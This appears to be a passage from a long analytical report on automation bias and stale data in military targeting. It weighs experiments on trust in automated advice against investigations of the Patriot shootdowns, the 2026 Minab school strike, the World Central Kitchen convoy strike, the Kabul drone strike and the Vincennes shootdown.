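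The objection is easier to assess with a rule for when a check is worthwhile. If a look would reliably reveal an error, checking pays when

probability of error × harm from acting on the error > cost of a look

Suppose that a look costs 1 unit and acting on a wrong item costs 10. For a fresh item the left side is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so a look isn't worth it. For an old item it is 0.40 × 10 = 4, so a look is well worth it. An operator who knows only the average error rate of 4.9% will get 0.49 for every item and check none of them. Over the 1,000 items, the possible policies cost:

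| Policy | Cost of looks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 490 | 490 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check only the old items | 100 | 90 | 190 |

Operators who cannot see how old each item of data is do better to check nothing than to check everything. If the display shows the ages, they can check only the old items and cut the total loss by more than half. The operator who checks nothing has reasoned correctly, but from a probability of the data being out of date that is too low for the old items.

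A mistaken strike may do thousands of times as much harm as taking another look at the target. If a crew can confirm a target by watching for another ten seconds, and a mistake could kill a family, the rule favours looking even when the data is fresh. The case for relying on the display is much stronger when looking again is dangerous, as at Sangin, where the platoon was under fire and a delay could also have led to deaths.

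Suppose that waiting two minutes for a fresh look carries a 20% risk that one soldier will die, and that a wrong strike would kill two people. An operator who goes by the average error rate expects striking at once to cause 0.049 × 2, or about 0.1 deaths, which is less than the 0.2 expected from waiting, and so strikes. But if the item is old, the expected loss from striking at once is 0.40 × 2, or 0.8 deaths, four times the loss from waiting. In this case, urgency can justify striking without another look only if the item is fresh.

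The rule excuses an operator only for what the operator could not have known. If the display shows that an item is old, the operator cannot justify trusting it by citing the feed's average record. If the display hides the item's age, relying on the display may be reasonable, but it is still dangerous because the operator cannot tell a 40% risk from a 5% one.

In between, an operator may know that some symbols are old but not which ones. That operator has a reason to ask about a symbol's age before a strike, even if the symbols are reliable on average. Asking takes much less effort than sending an aircraft for another look, and the answer may show that the second look is unnecessary. Designers can make checking easier by printing the age beside the symbol, where the operator can see it at a glance.

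### Not looking, or looking and yielding

The causes described so far fit two accounts of automation bias. In the attention account, which matches the weak form described earlier, people don't look at the contrary evidence. In the deference account, which matches the strong form, they look at it but still defer to the automation. Most experiments can't show which of these happened because they record only the final decision, which is the same in both cases.

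Skitka tried to separate the two by showing people all the evidence. Seventy students imagined they were pilots whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it, and the stakes made no difference. In a similar test with a car's warning system, 69 students also showed no overall preference for the computer.

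Skitka concluded that students in the simulator followed the wrong instructions because they did not check them. Other results from that experiment fit this explanation. The students knew that the gauges were always right and believed that the aid was right only about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), so if they had compared the two, they would have followed the gauges. The scenarios also suggest that people can use reliability well when they have it for each decision. But the scenarios were paper exercises with no joystick and no deadline, and they gave reliability as a percentage, whereas an operator who sees that a position is 12 minutes old still has to work out how likely it is to be wrong.

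The best evidence for deference comes from experiments that record people's opinions before they get advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which participants saw another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they were advised to and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Inattention can't explain the change, because these participants had already drawn a conclusion from the evidence. However, a game between strangers is very different from a decision to use force, and some participants may have supposed that the AI knew something they didn't.

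Inattention is the better-supported explanation for busy operators with several displays. Deference to the system seems more likely when a person has one question to answer and is unsure of the answer. Both can occur in the same crew, but they need different remedies. When operators aren't looking at the evidence, designers can move it to where they already look. This will do little for operators who see the evidence and still defer to the system. They may need an explanation of why the system is weak in this particular case.

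An experiment could distinguish between the attention and deference accounts by showing the age of the data beside each symbol and tracking participants' eyes. Before the software made a recommendation, participants would estimate the chance that the target was still there. If a participant attacked an empty position without ever looking at the age, that would support the attention account. The deference account would be supported if a participant read "12 minutes", gave the target a low chance of still being there and then attacked because the software recommended it. The experimenters would also need to ask participants what age they had seen, because people can look straight at a number without taking it in.

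This design could also reveal whether participants misjudge how much can change in 12 minutes, a third problem separate from missing the evidence or deferring to the machine. A participant might read the data's age correctly, remember it, and still be confident that a moving vehicle was where the symbol showed it.

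## What studies of military personnel show about trust in automated advice

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or civilian pilots, who may not treat automated advice as soldiers do. Investigations of two shootdowns in 2003 concluded that US Army missile crews trusted their system too much. More recent experiments with cadets and serving personnel have mostly found less overtrust than those investigations suggest, and one found strong distrust.

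### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

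The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains how the wrong symbol appeared. The software classified missiles partly by how they flew, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had also failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. The radar data was current, but the label was based on a short stretch of flight. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

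The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they contacted their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Under the accessibility test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, the case is a clearer example of overtrust than of automation bias, because the crew could not access the best contrary evidence. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

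After this shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

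The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a military finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a review of both incidents, doubts that the launch crew knew an aircraft was there. By his account, the officer misjudged both what the track was and what the system would do next. The second look failed because it depended on someone remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

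*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier report, contains the best-known description of the crews' attitude, an organisational culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not include the warnings about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 added to confidence in the system. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key posts.

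The British inquiry also found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the investigators relied on much of the same evidence. Hindsight may also have influenced their conclusions, though Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992.

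An organisation can also trust automation too little. Kahn and colleagues contrast Patriot, for which Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, with the Navy's similar Aegis system, in which several sailors identify each track. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a descending military aircraft, although the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

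Patriot crews' trust would have been easier to justify if enemy missiles had been common. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Suppose that the software wrongly reported a missile on one friendly flight in 20,000. That would produce about two false reports, so

share of missile reports that are false = 2 / (2 + 9) = 18%

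A crew could watch the system handle thousands of flights correctly and still face nearly a one-in-five chance that a missile report was wrong. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft. That proportion is similar, but the comparison is only illustrative because two events are too few to estimate a rate, investigators counted launches rather than all false reports, and the April track began with interference, not a misread aircraft. Still, it shows why a crew needs to know how often the system is right when it reports a missile, not just how often it is right overall.

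Accident investigations can't show how common overtrust is. Operators with the same training and trust also engaged real missiles nine times, at least eight times successfully. To find out how often people follow wrong advice, researchers have to give many people both right and wrong advice and compare their responses.

### How often cadets follow wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

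After a cadet's first answer, the experimenters offered advice in eight of the nine conditions, and the cadet could then keep or change the answer. They randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

The researchers compared the cadets with participants in an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. For the comparison, they selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the full sample, people were more likely to change their answers when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. The relation between automation bias and experience with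 AI resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. A statistical model limited to rounds with wrong AI advice gives a better sense of the risk. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, it estimates the chance of following the wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' odds of this error were about 60% lower, though the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 19% to 81%.

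Differences in skill at the task may explain part of the gap. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. The model partly accounts for this by adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

The researchers conclude that cadets' trust is better calibrated than the public's. Their best evidence is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%), whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% against 11.4%). Cadets responded similarly to AI and human advisers. These results show that cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about an adviser, but not that they could tell good advice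 from bad, because the experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random and both kinds of adviser were right equally often.

The researchers acknowledge that the study also can't establish that military education caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, but they also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were all at an American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited by the course director completed the survey.

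### Rejecting advice, or taking no notice of it

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that participants rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the public did so in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which would produce about 524 rounds, and the analysis includes 516.

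If every kept first answer counted as a rejection of the AI's advice, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice. The advice would have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. It is much more plausible that most of these cadets already agreed with the AI than that they truly rejected good advice 89% of the time, which is hard to believe. The researchers caution that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

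*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, provides better evidence of aversion. Researchers built a close replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high, but gives no effect sizes. Of the experiments described here, these had by far the most military participants and the most realistic aid.

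Refusing a strike that might kill many civilians may be the right decision, so a low approval rate is evidence of algorithm aversion only if the recommended strikes were justified. It is more informative to compare the AI with a human analyst who makes the same recommendation. If people approve the strike when the analyst recommends it but refuse it when the AI does, they are reacting to the source. Even then, the experiment would not show whether they trusted the AI too little or the analyst too much.

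Trainee officers in Australia showed no measurable tendency to follow or resist an automated aid. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe experiments from 2024 in which 81 trainees played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting fellow personnel near a checkpoint. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, filmed with actors, and could aim and shoot with a mouse. They were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, which were sometimes wrong.

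Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly. The object the person in the clip was carrying mattered far more. In the sharper versions of one scenario, the published estimates imply that participants were correct about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera. They often shot someone who posed no threat, an error called a false alarm in identification experiments. Correct labels could therefore have improved decisions considerably in this scenario, but there is no sign that they did. In the other scenario, participants were correct about 95% of the time, so labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

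The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the scenario with the camera, a correct label could have raised the odds of a correct decision by about half, or lowered them by about a third, compared with the average clip. Dobos and colleagues told participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. They also suggest that people may prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system.

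### What explanations change

*Black Box Warfare* also found that explaining the AI's recommendations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully. The second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario, according to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post. If the finding rests on comparing the two experiments, differences between their participants could account for some of the change. Randomly assigning participants to explained or unexplained advice within one experiment would provide stronger evidence.

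In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of simulated search missions to 78 online workers with no drone expertise and seven people with drone experience. The drones changed course autonomously, and the display gave the reasons. In one clip, a drone mistook an object for a person and started tracking it. Workers who saw this clip got only 23% of the mission's status right, compared with 62.5% for a clip in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven people with drone experience accepted the false detection.

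Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse. Their design only weakly supports that conclusion, because every clip had some form of explanation, leaving no baseline for comparison. The clip with the false detection may also have been harder to judge, since it drew ten of the 15 comments from workers who had trouble recognising objects in the video.

The study offers somewhat better evidence about how much detail to give. When two events happened at once, 64% of workers given brief explanations understood both, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. The groups were small, since each worker saw only one of five clips, but many comments described too much happening too quickly. Some workers also looked at the still pictures in the explanation box instead of the live video, and on a real mission those pictures would get older while the operator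 studied them.

The Israeli and American results are compatible if explanations make people more willing to accept advice of any quality. That helps people who were rejecting good advice, and harms those who were already accepting bad advice. Suppose that 95 of every 100 recommendations are right, and that an explanation raises approval of right ones from 60% to 80% and of wrong ones from 20% to 40%. Then

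extra right approvals = 95 × 0.20 = 19

extra wrong approvals = 5 × 0.20 = 1

The explanation does more good than harm only if a wrong approval is less than 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That may well not be true when a wrong approval could kill a family and a wrong rejection means waiting for another chance. An explanation is much more valuable if it raises approval of right recommendations without raising approval of wrong ones, and researchers have to report the two approval rates separately to show whether it does.

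### Why the results differ

One likely reason is what people expected to happen if they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice. A Patriot crew that ignored a true missile warning might have died within a minute. In the scenario given to Israeli participants, approving a bad strike would have killed civilians. In both cases people leaned towards the choice that seemed to avoid the worst immediate outcome, so the same person might overtrust a warning and distrust a recommendation to attack. The stakes made no difference in Skitka's paper scenarios, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but those participants were students who had no one to protect.

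Instructions probably also mattered. The Army trained Patriot crews to trust their system, whereas the Australian experimenters warned participants that the labels might be wrong. Only the West Point study randomly varied the description of the adviser, and cadets responded to it. What an organisation tells operators about a system's reliability may therefore influence them a good deal, for better or worse.

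The experiments with cadets also measured first reactions to an unfamiliar aid, whereas Patriot crews worked with the same system through long quiet periods. General Michael Vane, whose question to the Army Research Laboratory led to Hawley's review, described the crews' job as nearly 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The West Point survey put cadets under time pressure by allowing 7 or 10 seconds per picture, but it took a median of 12 minutes, too short to reproduce fatigue or the trust that builds up over months without a visible error.

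Participants also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. They made their decisions alone rather than in a team, and no superior demanded more targets, so they did not face the pressure on an officer who has to explain each rejection to an impatient commander.

None of the experiments with cadets required more than 12 decisions. Operators who review hundreds of recommendations may start to approve them by habit. Early reports of near-instant Lavender approvals suggest this, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports are probably wrong. They attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, testing individual operators would miss much of the problem, because an operator can apply a dangerously low confidence threshold without any bias.

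A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay separates the effect of targeting aids on human judgement from their effect on the scale and speed of attacks. Wrong approvals can become more numerous even as reviewers' judgement improves. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers approve 18% of the wrong ones, roughly the public's rate in the aircraft test, they approve 9. If training cuts that rate to 8% but the software now produces 5,000 recommendations with the same share of errors, 250 are wrong and reviewers approve 20.

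### From wrong advice to old data

These experiments tested how people respond to wrong or disputed advice. They didn't vary the age of the data, so they can't show how well soldiers would notice that a position was 12 minutes old, or what they would do about it.

The West Point results are the easiest to misapply to stale sensor data. In the easier rounds, a cadet could catch wrong advice by looking again at the picture of the aircraft, which contained the answer. An operator with an outdated map symbol often has no comparable evidence on the screen, in which case being good at rejecting advice that contradicts visible evidence does not help.

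The cadets' greater willingness to follow a well-tested adviser could also lead to mistakes, because an operator who relies on a tracker's good test record would be more likely to accept an old position from it. The cadets did use the information they had about reliability, which gives some reason to hope that they would also use the age of a position if the display showed it. But "12 minutes old" is not an explicit warning like "still in testing", and its importance depends on what the operator is looking at.

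The Australian participants ignored the labels and relied on their own eyes. This would protect them from an old label if they had live video of the person, but it could mislead them if the video was delayed or frozen. Dobos and colleagues varied the resolution of their clips but did not delay them.

Aversion to the Israeli targeting aid might also reduce the harm from old target records, since people who approve fewer recommendations will approve fewer outdated ones. But people with a general distrust of the aid would also reject recommendations based on current records, and the explanations that reduced distrust could remove the protection. A list of three sources behind a recommendation may look convincing even if all three are years old. The experimenters could use the same replica to test whether adding the sources' dates would change people's decisions.

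The largest gap in the evidence concerns omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that nobody has pointed out. An old position that isn't marked as old tends to cause this kind of error. The West Point experiment measured only commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. We can infer little from a low rate of commission errors about how often the same person would look for a problem without being prompted.

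## Strikes and shootdowns in which old or carried-over information played a part

Real attacks provide some of the evidence on omission errors that the experiments lack. Drone crews carried out two of the four attacks described here, on an aid convoy in Gaza in 2024 and on a car in Kabul in 2021. In the other two, a cruise missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, and a US warship shot down an airliner in 1988. No drone crew took part in those, but the people who made the decisions also depended on databases and displays.

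### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils, down from an earlier Iranian figure of 168. The missiles were Tomahawks, which planners normally aim before launch, so nobody was following the target on live video as a drone crew would.

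The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A fence went up between it and the base some time between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026), whose reporters reviewed satellite images of the site. The nearby watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the building had three public entrances and blue and pink walls. People briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the record to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

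Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that a US intelligence analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, and the Los Angeles Times carried a similar account. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

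The reviews may even have made the record look more reliable. Democratic Senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. If each revalidation also gave the record a newer date, as minor edits can, a planner in 2026 would have seen a recently approved entry.

### How old the Minab imagery was

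The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September findings on the case, including a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

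If both dates are right, the imagery was old but probably recent enough to reveal the mistake. The label was the oldest item. It described the building as it was before the fence went up, at least nine years before the strike. Analysts may have used the 2019 picture only to confirm that the base was still there, not to check what each building was for. That picture may also have been less sharp than the commercial one. In either case, a newer photograph would have helped only if someone had used it to check the label.

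People reviewing the target shortly before the Iran school strike may have had no reason to compare old and current images. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers usually look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison of images. Without a current image beside an old one, they would have seen little to doubt. US doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that it was unclear whether Central Command had requested vetting, though a former senior intelligence official thought that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

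### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July, CNN reported that the military's own systems had flagged the intelligence as old. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) cites three unnamed sources who said that senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

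If these sources are right, some people could still see how old the data was. The commanders would also have made the opposite error to automation bias, because they overrode a correct automated warning. How serious that was depends partly on how many targets had the same warning. The law professor Adil Haque noted that the intelligence on many of them was more than a decade old. An alert that appears on most of the targets in a list gives staff little help in deciding which to recheck first, but it is a strong reason to doubt the whole list.

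### Fewer reviewers and a faster pace

Bloomberg's September report cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary of the report, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

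The cuts probably mattered more in the months before the war than in the last days of planning. If one person needs an hour to check a building's current use, ten people working 12 hours a day would need just over eight days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 83. Even the full team could not have checked the whole list after the order for a large assault came in late February. But Albergotti's sources thought the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Ten people could have worked through such a list in peacetime, starting with the oldest records and the sites closest to homes and schools.

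### Whether AI contributed at Minab

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, US officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the analysts who built the target lists. They argued that software might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school. By September, officials involved in the review were listing overreliance on AI among the causes.

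These accounts are compatible if the March ones concern the source of the error and the September one concerns the failure to catch it. The database entry had been wrong for years, which can be explained without AI. Palantir's Maven system had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the Minab record. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

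The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's role in the campaign at a Palantir conference in March. He said that besides combining data, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack. A system can do all of this well even when the record it relies on is false, and the finished plan may then look thoroughly researched although nobody has looked at the building again.

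Staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the intelligence was current made an omission error, the strongest sign of automation bias in the case. But the evidence is weak. It comes from unnamed officials, and expecting software to catch old data doesn't prove that anyone skipped a check on this site because of it. The accessibility test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose is also inconclusive here, because recent pictures of the school existed but someone with a few minutes per target may have had no practical chance to find them.

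The September account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. If one system was issuing warnings about old intelligence, staff had less reason to rely on another to do so. Perhaps senior officials received the warnings and ignored them, while their staff working in Maven never saw them and wrongly assumed there were none.

### Official statements about Minab

The US government had published no findings by mid-October. In March, an official who was not authorised to speak publicly told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active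 cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*). That would explain why planners were interested in the area, but not why they listed the school building as a military target.

The reasons for the delay are also in dispute. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, but CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. That investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, and the official said that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth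 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

The claim that the building's label was out of date is much better supported than the others, because anyone can check it against dated satellite images. The claims about bypassed warnings and reliance on Maven come from unnamed sources, who may have had an interest in shifting blame to commanders, analysts or software.

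### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

Late on 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone crew fired on three cars of the aid charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, within about four minutes. All seven aid workers in the cars died. They had escorted trucks of food to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza, and had just left it.

The Israeli military published a summary of its inquiry four days later. During the delivery, its forces had seen a gunman on an aid truck and then a second gunman. After the cars left the warehouse, a commander wrongly assumed that the gunmen were inside them and belonged to Hamas. The inquiry found that the forces did not recognise the cars as the charity's, and that the strikes seriously violated the military's orders and procedures.

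The inquiry therefore supports the view that someone treated an old sighting as current, but it attributes that assumption to a commander as well as the drone crew. The crew also had what looked like new evidence. Israeli officers told reporters that the operators thought they saw someone with a gun get into one of the cars, and that the object was probably a bag. An earlier sighting of real gunmen would have made that mistake easier to make.

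The sighting's age was only part of the problem. The report was only minutes old and may have described the truck accurately, but the commander wrongly applied it to other vehicles. Tracking software can misplace a hostile label in the same way. A note that the gunman had last been seen 30 minutes earlier would have helped somewhat, but a note that he had last been seen on a truck would have helped more.

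The charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military, but according to the military, officers involved in the strike had missed messages explaining that the aid workers would leave the warehouse in cars. The charity's logo was on the cars' roofs, but the military said the drone's camera could not pick it up at night. In this case the older information, a plan agreed before the convoy set out, was more accurate than the live video.

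The charity said the Israeli military could not credibly investigate its own failure, and asked for an independent inquiry. The closest equivalent is a review for the Australian government by Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, published in August 2024. Binskin found that the convoy's locally hired armed guards had probably given the impression that Hamas was present, and that confirmation bias had probably made the errors worse. Neither account attributes the misidentification to a decision-support system.

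### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US Reaper drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

US intelligence had warned of another attack and of a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drone crews followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours after it stopped at a place that analysts associated with the Islamic State's Afghan branch. The crews saw people load containers into the car and thought the containers held explosives, though they probably held water. The crews also saw Ahmadi handle a computer bag, which seemed to match intelligence about how the attackers would carry a bomb.

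Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented the results in November 2021. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It differs from acting on outdated information, which was once accurate. The belief that Ahmadi was a bomber was never accurate. The crews had continuous fresh video, but watching more of it did not correct their mistake because they interpreted each new observation to fit that belief.

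A simple calculation shows how little some of those observations should have counted. Suppose that there was a 1% chance that this driver was the bomber. Suppose also that a crew following a bomber for a day would see containers go into the car 90% of the time, and that a crew following an ordinary aid worker would see the same thing 45% of the time. Then

odds after seeing the containers = (1 / 99) × (0.90 / 0.45) = 2 / 99

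The chance that the driver is the bomber rises only from 1% to about 2%. A crew that already expects explosives tends to think only about the 90% and forget how often an innocent person would do the same thing.

Outdated information may still explain why the crew fired with children nearby. Said reported that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but that this was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of civilians, possibly including children, seconds before the missile hit the car. It could have been reasonable to judge that the courtyard held no children as Ahmadi's car approached, but that judgment would have been wrong once the car had parked and his family came out to meet it.

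The two errors would have needed different corrections. Someone who kept watching the courtyard until launch might have seen the children. Saving Ahmadi would have required someone to ask what an innocent driver's day would look like. To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended measures that included assigning people to challenge the prevailing view. The public findings do not mention any software that recommended the strike.

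### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight with Iranian boats, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Crew members had identified it as an F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

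Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and investigators could check the crew's memories against data the ship's computers had recorded. The data showed that the airliner climbed steadily and sent only a civilian identification signal.

Fogarty attributed the false military signal to an outdated setting. To read an aircraft's identification signal, an operator placed an electronic window over its position, and the window stayed there until the operator moved it. It remained over Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. At 300 knots an aircraft covers nearly 14 kilometres in that time. The window probably picked up a current signal from a military aircraft at the airfield the airliner had left, and the operator took it for the airliner's.

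A reused track number caused similar confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, gave it 4131. When the ships' data link matched the two tracks, both ships' displays used 4131, and 4474 later went to a different aircraft. Fisher and Kingma (2001) argue that this misled the captain. By their account, shortly before firing, he asked what 4474 was doing and was told about the other aircraft, which was descending far away.

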